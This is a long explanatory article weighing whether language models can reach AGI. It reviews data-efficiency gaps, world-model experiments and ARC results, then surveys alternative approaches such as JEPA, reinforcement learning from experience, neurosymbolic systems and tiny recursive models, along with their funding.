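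Byrnes also has a better version of the driving example, in which a general learning program spends the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then gets 30 hours in a car. He says no existing program could drive like a human after that. If one could, someone would have done it already, because it would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

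*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that model size explains a large part of the gap, though it accepts that a few ideas are still missing. Tesla's Hardware 4 has 16 GB of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each, while the brain has around 150 trillion synapses. The paper gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, an existing RL system that plans with a learned model of its environment, could learn to drive as well as a human from about two years of varied driving. That is much less experience than today's self-driving systems use, but still far more than a human learner's 30 hours.

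#### Does the gap matter?

Developers have had little reason to economize on text. The same post describes work from 2026 in which a language model first trained on about 160 million tokens of abstract moving patterns generated by a simple program. After ordinary pretraining, it did better than a model whose preliminary training had used ten times as many tokens of web text. Training on the same text up to four times also works almost as well as training on the same amount of new text. Data efficiency can clearly improve somewhat, but these gains are small compared with a factor of 100,000.

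The gap continues after pretraining. Patel points out that an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language. But AI developers hire at least hundreds of experts to write examples and grading rules for each skill. In RL, a model may attempt a single task hundreds or thousands of times.

RL is especially inefficient on long tasks. In pretraining, a model gets a correction at every token, while a pass-or-fail reward in RL carries at most one bit of information, however much the model wrote before receiving it. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that RL gains less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens for the longest chains of reasoning.

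All this matters less commercially than one might expect, because a developer pays for the training once and can spread the cost over billions of uses. Patel compares today's models to a person who has to read every public code repository before becoming a competent programmer. Nobody would pay to train such a person, who could work on only one project at a time, but a model can work on many at once.

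The data gap is therefore strong evidence that people learn differently from language models, but much weaker evidence that language models can't reach AGI. The gap is most likely to limit language models in work where little data exists and trial and error is slow, such as running an unusual business or starting a new field of science.

### Understanding how the world works

Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of deep learning, told an audience in December 2025 that language models are "like a dress rehearsal" for AGI and lack world models, according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*. LeCun's alternative to language models also centres on world models. Experiments can partly answer whether predicting sequences can produce a world model, and researchers have run them in small worlds whose rules they know completely.

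One encouraging early result came in 2022, when Kenneth Li and colleagues trained GPT-style transformers on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving them the board or the rules. The models still tended to produce legal moves, and the researchers could work out the state of the board from the models' internal activity using a simple classifier, called a probe.

#### The taxi experiment

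A language model's ability to propose legal moves in a game is weak evidence that it has a world model. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, illustrate this with a version of Connect Four in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the whole board is full. If each column can hold 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, still proposes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

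Their main experiment used the streets of Manhattan, represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way connections. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides, generated routes, and wrote each route as a list of compass directions. They then trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the next direction. They trained some models only on the shortest routes, some on the shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and some on random walks through the city.

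Nearly every next turn the models predicted was legal, and the model trained on shortest routes found the shortest path between new pairs of points 97% of the time. A probe could identify the current intersection in more than 90% of cases.

Vafa and colleagues then ran two further tests. The first, which they call compression, checks whether the model allows the same continuations after two routes that end at the same intersection and have the same destination. The second, which they call distinction, takes two routes that lead to different situations and checks whether the model identifies which continuations are possible after only one of them. They also forced some models off course by replacing a proposed turn with a random legal one.

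| Training routes | Compression precision (1 is perfect) | Distinction recall (1 is perfect) | Valid routes without detours | Valid routes with a 10% chance of a detour at each turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% |
| Shortest, with altered distances | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 3% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% |

A 1% chance of a detour at each turn reduced the share of the first model's routes that were valid from 99% to 69%. When the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the routes of the model trained on random walks, it contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Occasional slips don't explain this, because when the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan.

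The random-walk model's success with detours matters as much as the strange map. Shortest routes contain no wrong turns, so a model trained only on them gets no examples of recovering from one. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in the two Othello models from 2022. The model trained on synthetic games still played almost perfectly after forced detours, while the one trained on championship games failed immediately. So the variety of the training data makes a large difference, and predicting the next token can produce a fairly robust model of a small world. RL may help language models partly for the same reason, since it trains them on the situations their own mistakes lead to.

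The 2024 study also tested language models that people actually used, though they are now several generations old. GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle in a set with three people and three chairs. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often accepted a further clue after one set and rejected it after the other, and it scored only 0.21 on compression.

#### Kepler without Newton

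Planets are a harder test, because one simple law explains many different observations. Johannes Kepler could predict orbits from geometric patterns. Isaac Newton explained the orbits with a law of gravitation that also applies to much else. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer trained to predict orbits would learn Newton's law or only patterns like Kepler's.

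Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on 20 billion tokens of the planets' positions. It predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of the variation that a model accounts for) above 0.9999. The researchers then trained it further to predict the force on a planet, and searched for the formula that best described its predictions.

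Under Newton's law, the force between two bodies is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was close to Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

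They call what they measured inductive bias, the way a learner tends to generalize when the data leave several answers open. In Othello, their models tended to treat two different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. This makes sense for predicting the next move, but it throws away information that another task might need.

Changing the architecture didn't solve the problem. Vafa and colleagues compared the transformer with two older recurrent networks and two versions of Mamba. The transformer consistently did worse than the others on a simple task, tracking a position along a line. With five possible positions, it scored 0.48 for treating equivalent histories alike, while the others scored 0.57 to 0.78. All five models did poorly on Othello. A hybrid might therefore track a changing situation a little better than a pure transformer, but these results give no reason to expect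 it to learn the rules of a more complicated world.

*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines why the orbit model failed, and according to its subtitle, inductive biases guide the world models that transformers learn. This fits with earlier work by Lemos and colleagues, who in 2023 used another type of neural network to recover the law of gravitation from orbital data, after building Newton's laws of motion into the network's design. So a neural network can find the law, but it needs some help to reach the right kind of explanation.

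These results may not carry over to today's language models, because the orbit model was tiny and was trained only on coordinates, whereas a leading language model has read physics textbooks and can write a simulation. Still, a model that can state Newton's law won't necessarily use it when a question doesn't mention physics. The experiments do show that accurate prediction alone is poor evidence of understanding, and that a model can seem reliable until it meets an unfamiliar case. They don't support the stronger claim that learning from text can never produce a good world model.

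### New ideas

Yuan Cao, who used to work at DeepMind and now runs the startup Unreasonable Labs, told Transformer that a language model is "a very, very dense net" that more data and parameters make denser but that will always have holes. He thinks people come up with concepts such as number and entropy by continually revising a network of ideas, whereas a trained language model can only recombine what it has stored. His company therefore combines language models with symbolic reasoning, which goes against Sutton's Bitter Lesson.

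The company's own demonstration shows how difficult novelty is to judge. An engineer asked its system for a 3D-printed sheet that would be strong, flexible and light, and it suggested a layered lattice modelled on a butterfly's wing. Transformer's journalists gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8 and got an answer that looked similar to them, though they are not experts. Scientists had been publishing papers on such lattices for decades, so the idea may not have been new to the system even if it surprised the engineer.

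One way around this is to use puzzles that are unlikely to be in the training data. The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI tests have served this purpose, and some critics expected language models to do badly on them for a long time. In ARC-AGI-2, the test-taker has to work out the rule behind a few examples of coloured grids. In May 2025, 3.0% was a good score for a language model on this test. By July 2026, the top score was 92.5%.

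ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with small interactive games whose rules and goals a player has to discover by playing. The best score was 0.50% at its release in March 2026. By September it was 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness, the software it uses to run every model for comparison. AI systems have also solved problems in FrontierMath Erdős, a collection of open mathematical questions. These solutions are in one respect stronger evidence of originality than puzzle scores, because the problems had no known answers to memorize.

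Language models can solve unfamiliar puzzles, which some people predicted they would fail at. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* takes the results on ARC, a benchmark of such puzzles, as a sign that a model with good enough prior knowledge can learn a new abstract pattern from almost as few examples as a person. But an ARC score measures only how a model performs after training, and a developer might have needed millions of practice tasks to produce a model that learns one new puzzle quickly.

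The tests also leave out much of what Cao, Byrnes and Sutton care about. A puzzle has a definite solution that a computer can check, and a model doesn't have to remember it afterward. In mathematics, a person has usually chosen the problem and stated it precisely. Proving an open conjecture is new work by any ordinary standard, but it is different from noticing that a field needs a concept nobody has defined, which benchmark scores don't measure.

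### Does the brain use a better algorithm?

In his 2025 post *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes proposed a much harder test, which is to found a company and grow it to $1 billion in yearly revenue without human help. He doesn't expect a language model ever to pass. Groups of people have built such companies without help from any higher intelligence, so some algorithm must be able to do it. He thinks the human brain runs that algorithm and that language models run a different one.

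Byrnes starts from the cortex, the folded outer part of the brain, which has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. He sees it as a mostly uniform learning system that begins life with random connections. Its learning procedure has to fit in the genome along with the instructions for the rest of the body, so it can't be enormously complicated. Human brains have changed little in evolutionary terms since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet the same basic design has allowed people to develop farming, science and computers, which evolution could not have prepared it for.

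From this he concludes that there is a fairly simple "core of intelligence" that researchers haven't found. He thinks language models lack it and get their abilities from imitation. For example, he says that children who grow up without a grammatical language will create one, as deaf children did with Nicaraguan Sign Language, but that a language model that had never seen grammatical text wouldn't.

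Byrnes guesses that human-level AI running at human speed would need about as much computing power as one consumer gaming GPU, even to train from scratch. In the same post, he says that training would take 1,000 times less computation than the language models of 2022. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and a thousandth of that is 2 × 10²². Ten of NVIDIA's H100 chips, at about 10¹⁵ operations a second each, could do that in 23 days at full speed. This is close to the couple of weeks he expects such a training run to last.

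Byrnes also guesses that it would take only 0 to 30 person-years of research to turn the new approach into superintelligence, meaning AI that can work out almost anything much better and faster than people. He counts from when the approach first does something impressive, so his estimate leaves out the discovery itself, which he expects to be hard.

#### How much the brain proves

The brain proves that a physical system can learn from little language, retain what it learns, and learn well enough to found new sciences. This is good evidence that better learning algorithms than today's are possible, but much weaker evidence about how simple they are. Three gigabytes is small for a trained neural network but very large for a computer program. Nobody knows how the cortex works, as Byrnes himself stresses. There are dozens of theories about what its layers do, and he describes the simulations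 based on them as unimpressive toys.

Byrnes's claim about the gaming GPU is the weakest part of his case. He bases it on his views about which computations the brain performs, which he defends elsewhere. If each of the brain's 150 trillion synapses did the job of one 4-bit parameter, the parameters would fill 75 TB, thousands of times the memory of a gaming GPU. Byrnes would reject that comparison, because he thinks brains are nothing like huge language models. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* concludes that training an AGI would probably take at least 1,000 times more compute than the best consumer GPU can supply. It agrees that the code could be short, perhaps a few hundred lines, but argues that learning from little data generally means doing more computation on each piece of it. The estimates differ so much because neither side has a working system to measure.

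#### Would someone have found it already?

Byrnes thinks AI companies could all have missed a simple method, even though they have spent billions looking for better ones. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs in technologies with great profit potential are rare, but mentions wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin as inventions that could have come years earlier. He also compares the search to the one for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture that remains unproved despite a million-dollar prize, even though its proof might be short and elegant.

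These examples make it plausible that a simple algorithm is still undiscovered. In a long comment under the post, one reader raises the more damaging objection that researchers will find worse versions first. An early version might need 1,000 times as much computation as a brain to learn equally well. A company with a large data centre could still run it, or combine it with a language model, so it would be useful long before anyone had a version that ran on a gaming GPU.

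Language models are an example. According to the comment, a 30-page guide could explain most of how they work, but making them as good as they are took years of research. Byrnes prefers the example of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go. He says that getting such a program to the level of a skilled human is hard, but making it far better than any human then takes little extra work. The commenter estimates that going from the first level to the second in Go would take 30 to 300 times more computation. Computers also took many years to go from good amateur play to beating the best humans in both games.

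Byrnes replies to this kind of argument by asking what would slow the work down once researchers understood the main idea, given that neuroscientists have already published about 100,000 papers on the details of the brain. The commenter answers that making an inefficient algorithm efficient takes a long time in itself. This seems more likely, because most machine learning methods have developed that way. It is strong evidence against the estimate of 0 to 30 person-years, but hardly any evidence against the existence of a better algorithm.

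The missing idea also may not be as far from language models as the cortex is. Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* asks how large a change AGI would need, and lists the landmark discoveries behind today's models, from neural networks in the 1950s to chain of thought in 2024. A method for continual learning might be a smaller change, like the more recent ones, and developers could add it to a language model within a year or two of finding it.

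#### Could language models get there first?

Even if a better algorithm exists, language models might reach AGI before anyone finds it. Byrnes responds that he doesn't believe language models will ever scale to superintelligence, however much RL or surrounding software people add, but he says he won't argue for this in the post. He accepts that he could be wrong and expects the matter to become clear fairly soon.

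Developments since mid-2025 count somewhat against Byrnes. Results such as those on ARC-AGI-3 came from language models with more training, which he calls the wrong kind of algorithm. No system has passed his own test, founding a billion-dollar company, since that takes years of learning from a particular market. But few skilled people could pass it either, so a system could fail it and still count as an AGI.

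A commenter on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* expects language models to grow from about ten trillion parameters towards a quadrillion, and RL to make them useful even though they need so much data. The commenter thinks the result would probably be AGI, but a "hobbled" kind that learns deep new skills slowly and so doesn't lead quickly to superintelligence. How far such a system could get depends on how much intellectual work consists of tasks common enough to train for in advance. As Patel says, this is more a question about the nature of jobs than about AI research.

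## What are the main alternatives, and how well do they work?

People who expect language models to fall short of AGI have begun building other kinds of systems, some with more than a billion dollars in funding. None of these systems can yet do nearly as wide a range of work as a chatbot. The evidence for them comes from robot arms, board games and puzzles, and its strength depends heavily on how much help each system had.

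### Predicting without pixels or words

Yann LeCun left Meta to build world models at his own startup (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). These models build on his 2022 proposal, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which addresses a problem with learning from video.

Suppose a leaf is equally likely to blow left or right, so that one pixel in the next frame will be either black (0) or white (1). A model minimizes its expected squared error by predicting 0.5, a grey that never occurs. A video generator can avoid the grey by picking one of the two outcomes at random, but it still has to use part of its capacity to draw leaves.

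A JEPA first uses a network called an encoder to turn the video into lists of numbers, called a representation. It then predicts the representation of the missing parts. If the encoder omits the leaves, the model doesn't have to predict them. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes this as a shift from "generative" to "predictive" learning, in which a model learns which aspects of the future are predictable and relevant.

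Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained such a model on more than a million hours of internet video. They removed patches from a clip y to get an incomplete clip x, and minimized

‖P(Δ, E(x)) − sg(Ē(y))‖₁.

Here E is the encoder, Δ marks the missing patches, P is a network that predicts their representations, and the double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences. Ē is a second copy of the encoder, which processes the complete clip.

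The model can reduce this loss to zero without learning anything. If the encoder outputs the same numbers for every video, the predictor is always right. Researchers call this collapse.

V-JEPA 2 has two protections against collapse. The first is the stop-gradient, written "sg", so training moves the prediction toward the target but not the reverse. The second is that the copy Ē changes slowly. After each training step, its weights θ̄ become mθ̄ + (1 − m)θ, where θ is the current encoder's weights and m is slightly below 1. With m = 0.999, the copy moves a thousandth of the way toward the current encoder. The useless solution still has zero loss, so these measures only make training unlikely to reach it. Some related methods add a penalty when representations vary too little from one example to the next.

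Because of this loophole, a low loss is poor evidence that a JEPA has learned well. In a language model, a lower loss means better predictions of real text. To measure what V-JEPA 2 had learned, researchers had to freeze its encoder and train small classifiers on the output. Increasing the training set from 2 million to 22 million videos raised average accuracy on six classification tasks by 1.0 point, and increasing the model from 300 million to a billion parameters added another 1.5. Longer training and larger, longer clips brought the total gain to 4 points and the final score to 88.2%. Scaling helps, but these figures don't provide formulas like those developers use to forecast a language model's loss.

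#### From watching to acting

Watching videos doesn't teach a model what its own actions will do. Assran and colleagues therefore froze the encoder and trained a second network, with about 300 million parameters, on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. The recordings included the arm's position in each frame, so the researchers could calculate how it had moved. The recordings didn't include rewards or any indication of whether the arm had succeeded at its task. The network learned to predict the representation of the next frame from the current frame and the arm's movement.

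To give this system (V-JEPA 2-AC) a task, a person supplies a photograph of the desired result. The software encodes the photograph as z_g and looks for the movements a that minimize

‖P(a; s, z) − z_g‖₁,

where s is the arm's position and z represents what the camera currently sees. It tries 800 random movements, samples new ones around the best of them, and repeats this for ten rounds. The arm then moves by at most about 13 cm, the camera takes another picture, and planning starts again. Frequent replanning makes the system tolerant of errors. In one reaching task, the movement that the model rated best was only about half as long as the correct one.

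The researchers tested the system in two laboratories that didn't appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a model that imitates recorded robot movements.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
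| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

Each figure comes from only 20 trials, so small differences mean little, but most of the gaps between the two systems are large. Octo also started with more than a million recorded robot trajectories, while V-JEPA 2-AC used 23,000. These results are good evidence that training on passive video can greatly reduce the robot data a system needs.

The result is much weaker evidence of general planning, because people had already broken the pick-and-place tasks into parts. They supplied two extra photographs, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination, and the software switched between goals after a fixed number of steps. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

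Longer plans are difficult because each prediction starts from the previous one, so errors accumulate. The number of possible plans also grows exponentially. With ten options at each step, there are ten billion possible ten-step plans. LeCun's supporters hope that world models will eventually plan abstract work such as entering a new market, which could take thousands of steps and whose result can't be shown in a photograph.

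More recent work from LeCun and his collaborators has had mixed results. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that preprints from his circle in late May supported JEPA's training target but showed that current models remain brittle. Cadot's *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* (2026) describes a study that LeCun and Randall Balestriero put online on 29 October, which claims that a small model with good training data forms a better picture of the world than an LLM 660 times its size. If the result holds up, it supports LeCun's view that the choice of data and training target can matter more than size. Researchers would still have to show that a JEPA can use that better picture to do useful work outside the laboratory.

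### Generating the world in pixels

Other researchers want world models to produce images. Google's Genie 3 turns a text prompt into a photorealistic scene that a person or an AI agent can move around in. An agent could practise there without breaking anything, but Transformer reports that the scenes last only a few minutes and allow little more than walking and jumping.

Assran and colleagues compared the two kinds of world model. They adapted Cosmos, a video generator with 7 billion parameters trained on 20 million hours of video, and used it to plan movements in the same way. Cosmos needed four minutes to choose each movement, while V-JEPA 2-AC needed 16 seconds and evaluated ten times as many options. In the same laboratory, the arm picked up and placed the cup in 80% of trials and the box in 50% with V-JEPA 2-AC, but never managed either with Cosmos.

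The comparison favours JEPA somewhat, since JEPA's developers ran it and knew of no earlier attempt to control a robot with Cosmos. With a faster generator, the system could also consider more options. But the comparison does show how much computation planning takes when a system has to generate video for every option.

Realistic images can also be wrong about the world. World Labs, which the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li co-founded in 2024, wrote that Genie 3 and its own video generator show "what a viewer would see, not what is". A generated city may look perfect from above but stop making sense when someone tries to drive through it. The company's first product, Marble, instead creates 3D scenes that users can download, so a building stays in place when nobody is looking at it. This solves part of the problem, but a stored shape doesn't include an object's weight or what will happen if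 somebody pushes it.

Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model startup Odyssey, told Transformer that today's general-purpose world models are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents", comparing them to a language model from 2019. Improving them will take far more data, ideally first-person video of ordinary tasks, and startups already pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry. World models may avoid the limits of text, but like language models they need data at scale, and the kind they need is scarcer.

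### Learning only from experience

Developers already train language models with some reinforcement learning (RL), usually on tasks with answers that a computer can check. David Silver, who led RL research at DeepMind, wants to build systems that gain their knowledge through RL from the start, without human text. He founded Ineffable Intelligence to do this.

The algorithm that Sutton and Barto described in the 1980s, temporal-difference learning, lets a system learn before it knows how a task will end. It keeps an estimate V(s) of the future reward from each situation s. After moving to a new situation s′ and receiving reward r, it makes the update

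V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)].

The number α sets how far the estimate moves, and γ reduces the value of later rewards. The expression in brackets is the difference between the system's new estimate and its old one. A similar signal appears in the brain's dopamine system.

Suppose a robot walks from room A to room B and then to an exit, where it receives a reward of 1. Let α = 0.5 and γ = 1, with both estimates starting at zero.

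| After trip | V(A) | V(B) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.875 |

On the first trip the robot learns only about B. On the second, it moves from A to a room it already expects to lead to a reward, so V(A) rises by half of 0.5. The estimates gradually approach 1.

With 1,000 rooms in a row, the estimate for the first room would stay at zero until the 1,000th trip, because the information moves back only one room per trip. Practical systems speed this up by carrying rewards back over many steps at once, but none of them can learn from a reward until it has found the exit at least once.

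#### Why games are easier

DeepMind's AlphaZero used a neural network that took a board position and estimated who would win and which moves were promising. A search program used these estimates to examine possible continuations. AlphaZero played against itself, and the network learned from these games to imitate the search's choices and predict the actual winner. A better network improved the search, which provided better examples for the network. AlphaZero beat Stockfish, the leading chess program, without training on any human games.

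A learning system has several advantages in games that it lacks in most work. The rules provide an exact simulator and an undisputed result. A system that plays against itself always has an opponent of about its own strength. Even if both players in Go move at random, one of them wins, so the system can start learning from the first game. By contrast, a system choosing at random would need about 10²⁰ attempts to succeed once at a task that requires 20 correct choices from ten options each.

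The number of attempts matters too. DeepMind reported that AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess. A business strategy that takes a year to succeed or fail can't be tested nearly that many times. Self-driving cars have a milder version of this problem. Waymo's system has driven more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation, and it still makes odd mistakes.

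More complicated games have sometimes needed human data as well. AlphaStar, which reached the top level in the video game StarCraft II in 2019, first learned from recordings of human matches. Three of the six people who joined Ineffable as "cofounders" in 2026 had worked on AlphaStar (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*). They will know from experience what human examples can contribute and how hard it may be to do without them.

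#### The era of experience

In an April 2025 paper on what they call the "era of experience", Silver and Sutton predicted that agents would gain superhuman abilities by learning mainly from the results of their own actions, and that this experience would eventually far exceed the supply of human data (summarized in The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*). The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* emphasizes that these agents would plan with world models and learn continually over months or years.

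Silver and Sutton propose taking rewards from measurements of the world. An agent that helps someone get fit could use the person's heart rate, sleep and daily steps, and adjust how much each one counts based on the person's feedback. This is a sensible way to begin, but it works best where somebody already knows what to measure. An agent cannot measure within a week whether a new scientific concept is worth pursuing. Measurements can also reward the wrong behaviour, such as encouraging someone to walk on an injured foot to raise their step count.

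Sutton has since founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, they call synthetic data "a big mistake". Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is much more complicated than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting what it has learned. If they are right, AlphaZero is a poor model for general intelligence, because it had a perfect simulator.

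Sutton also says that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backprop. The published version regularly resets a few little-used units, mainly to keep a network able to learn new things, which is a different problem from forgetting old skills. Solving both problems would help every kind of AI, including language models.

### Combining neural networks with explicit rules

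In the 1970s AI researchers asked doctors how they recognized bacterial infections and turned the answers into a program made of hundreds of if-then rules. People could follow the program's reasoning, but it contained only what the doctors could put into words. Neurosymbolic systems are designed to keep the clarity of such rules while using a neural network for everything that is hard to write down.

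The symbolic part can do different jobs. In DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, from 2024, it does most of the reasoning, using fixed rules to derive whatever follows from a diagram. When the rules don't produce a proof, a small transformer suggests an additional point or line. On 30 geometry problems from mathematical olympiads, the rules alone solved 14 and the combination solved 25.

That doesn't mean the task required explicit rules. In July 2025 a version of Gemini solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad while working entirely in ordinary language. The symbolic engine had helped make up for a weak neural network, and it became less necessary as networks improved.

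Explicit rules may last longer as a way of checking results. Lean is a programming language for mathematics in which a computer can verify every step of a proof. *AI #196*, a newsletter by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that Claude and Levent Alpoge have produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000. Nobody could reliably check even the short version by reading it. Because Lean verifies the steps, mathematicians can concentrate on whether the formal statement being proved is really the Riemann hypothesis. If it is, Lean gives them reason to trust a proof whose ideas came from a language model.

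By this standard, a coding agent that runs a compiler and a set of tests is also neurosymbolic. The label then covers much of what language models already do, so it hardly describes an alternative to them.

Yuan Cao's company, Unreasonable Labs, has the more ambitious goal of building a system that can change its structure of concepts after training. The company markets its platform as a way to generate scientific hypotheses and plan experiments.

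A convincing test would run the same language model with and without the symbolic component, using the same amount of computation each time. The closest thing to such a test is the butterfly-wing design, which Claude roughly matched on its own, and that result gives no reason to think the symbolic component was necessary. A fairer test would use problems without published solutions.

### Copying the design of the brain

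Steven Byrnes has a fairly specific idea of how the brain's undiscovered algorithm is organized. In *My AGI Threat Model* he describes an AGI with three learned parts and a reward function.

The world model learns concepts and predicts what will happen. The value function estimates how desirable each concept is, and learns by something like the temporal-difference rule above. The planner looks for actions that the world model predicts will lead to something the value function rates highly. Unlike the other parts, the reward function is written by programmers, and it provides the signal that trains the value function.

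Byrnes gives the example of an AGI trying to invent a better microscope. When its planner finds that a smaller laser would make this possible, its value function has to assign a high value to inventing one, so that the AGI can work on it as a goal in its own right. The system has to learn this during use, because it may not have had the idea of a smaller laser an hour earlier. Byrnes therefore assumes that all three parts start with random weights and never stop learning.

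Byrnes's design has much in common with Silver's and LeCun's plans. V-JEPA 2-AC also predicts the results of actions and searches for good ones, but it measures success by how closely the result matches a photograph of the goal. Byrnes's system would judge abstract ideas, including ones that can't be photographed. It would also choose its own intermediate goals, which people had to supply for V-JEPA 2-AC's robot arm.

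Nobody has built the complete system, though simpler versions work in games. DeepMind's MuZero learned a model of chess, Go and Atari games without being given the rules, and used it to plan. DreamerV3, from 2023, learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples, partly by practising inside its own world model. It received a reward for each of 12 steps towards a diamond, so its designers had already worked out a path.

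These results make model-based RL credible, because the same general method has worked in quite different games. They offer less support for Byrnes's stronger claim that a brain-like version would learn far more efficiently than anything available today. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist who now runs the research organization Convergent Research, told Transformer that people may be better only at learning what matters in the human world. If so, some of the brain's efficiency may come from built-in preferences, such as newborn babies' interest in faces, which could be of little use to an AI that studies proteins.

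### Small networks that repeat their steps

An approach that needs much less compute has had surprising success with puzzles. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung published in October 2025, has only 7 million parameters. It keeps a current answer y and numerical working notes z. A two-layer network revises z six times, using the puzzle, the answer and the existing notes, and then revises y. It runs this cycle three times per round, for up to 16 rounds.

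One round uses 3 × 7 × 2 = 42 layers, and 16 rounds use 672, but the model stores weights for only two layers. During training, the software compares the answer y with the correct solution after every round, so the network learns to improve an imperfect answer.

TRM scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, slightly ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading language model at the time. It also solved 87% of a set of extremely hard sudokus after training on 1,000 puzzles and shuffled versions of them. These results are strong evidence that repeated computation can replace a great many parameters, at least on puzzles of this kind.

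But each network learns only one type of puzzle. The model that solves sudokus can't solve mazes, and neither it nor the maze model can read a question. For ARC, training also includes the worked examples that come with the test puzzles. Language models have since far surpassed TRM on ARC-AGI-2.

An earlier network of this type, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, had a fast and a slow part that its developers compared to processes in the brain. The ARC Prize Foundation found that replacing this structure with an ordinary transformer of similar size made little difference. Most of the benefit came from having the model improve its answer repeatedly. Developers can add that technique to a language model, and looped transformers such as Inkling 2 Mini already do something similar.

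### The money behind the alternatives

Investors have put large sums into these ideas at a very early stage. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. It then employed about a dozen researchers and planned to have 50 within six months, according to IO+'s *Europe’s $1B AI bet* (2026). Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said the company is starting with fundamental research and shouldn't be expected to release a product in three months, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. He also joked that within six months every company would call itself a world model to raise money.

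Ineffable raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of about $5 billion. Exame's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás da startup bilionária de IA* (2026) notes that the company had no established product, and that well-known AI researchers can now attract billion-dollar investments on their reputations before they release anything. In June the company chose Google Cloud to supply its computing power, including Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips, according to *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026).

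World Labs is further along. It already sells Marble and had raised $1.23 billion by February 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Why AMD is buying World Labs*. In September the chipmaker AMD agreed to buy it for about $8.2 billion in stock. The companies expect to complete the deal by the end of 2026, and Li will become AMD's chief scientist. World Labs has also released its newest model, Atlas, to developers, according to the DeepLearning.AI newsletter issue *Jensen Huang's Nvidia legacy, Claude Fable 5.2 and Anthropic's IPO*.

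The price shows that World Labs is valuable to AMD, but not necessarily that AMD is betting on world models to lead to AGI. AMD says the researchers will help it understand how AI models are changing and what its future chips should do, according to IT-Online's *AMD to acquire World Labs to advance AI compute* (2026). Li gives a similar reason for selling, saying that World Labs needs to get "closer to the hardware", according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD acquires AI legend Fei-Fei Li's World Labs for $8.2 billion*.

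Unreasonable Labs raised $13.5 million in March 2026, about 1/76 of what AMI Labs received. The gap may reflect the founders' fame more than the strength of the two approaches. But with this budget, Unreasonable's neurosymbolic research will have to rely on language models that other companies have trained, whereas Ineffable and AMI Labs can afford to train large systems of their own.

| Approach | Learning signal | Best demonstrated result | Main obstacle | Use of language models |
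|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA world models | Error in predicting representations of missing or future video | V-JEPA 2-AC picked up and placed a cup in 16 of 20 trials in unfamiliar laboratories | Short plans, with goals that people supply as photographs | None for planning; optional for answering questions about video |
| Generative world models | Error in generating images, video or 3D scenes | Genie 3 creates interactive scenes that last a few minutes | Physical consistency, cost of planning and scarce first-person video | Not the core, though many accept text prompts |
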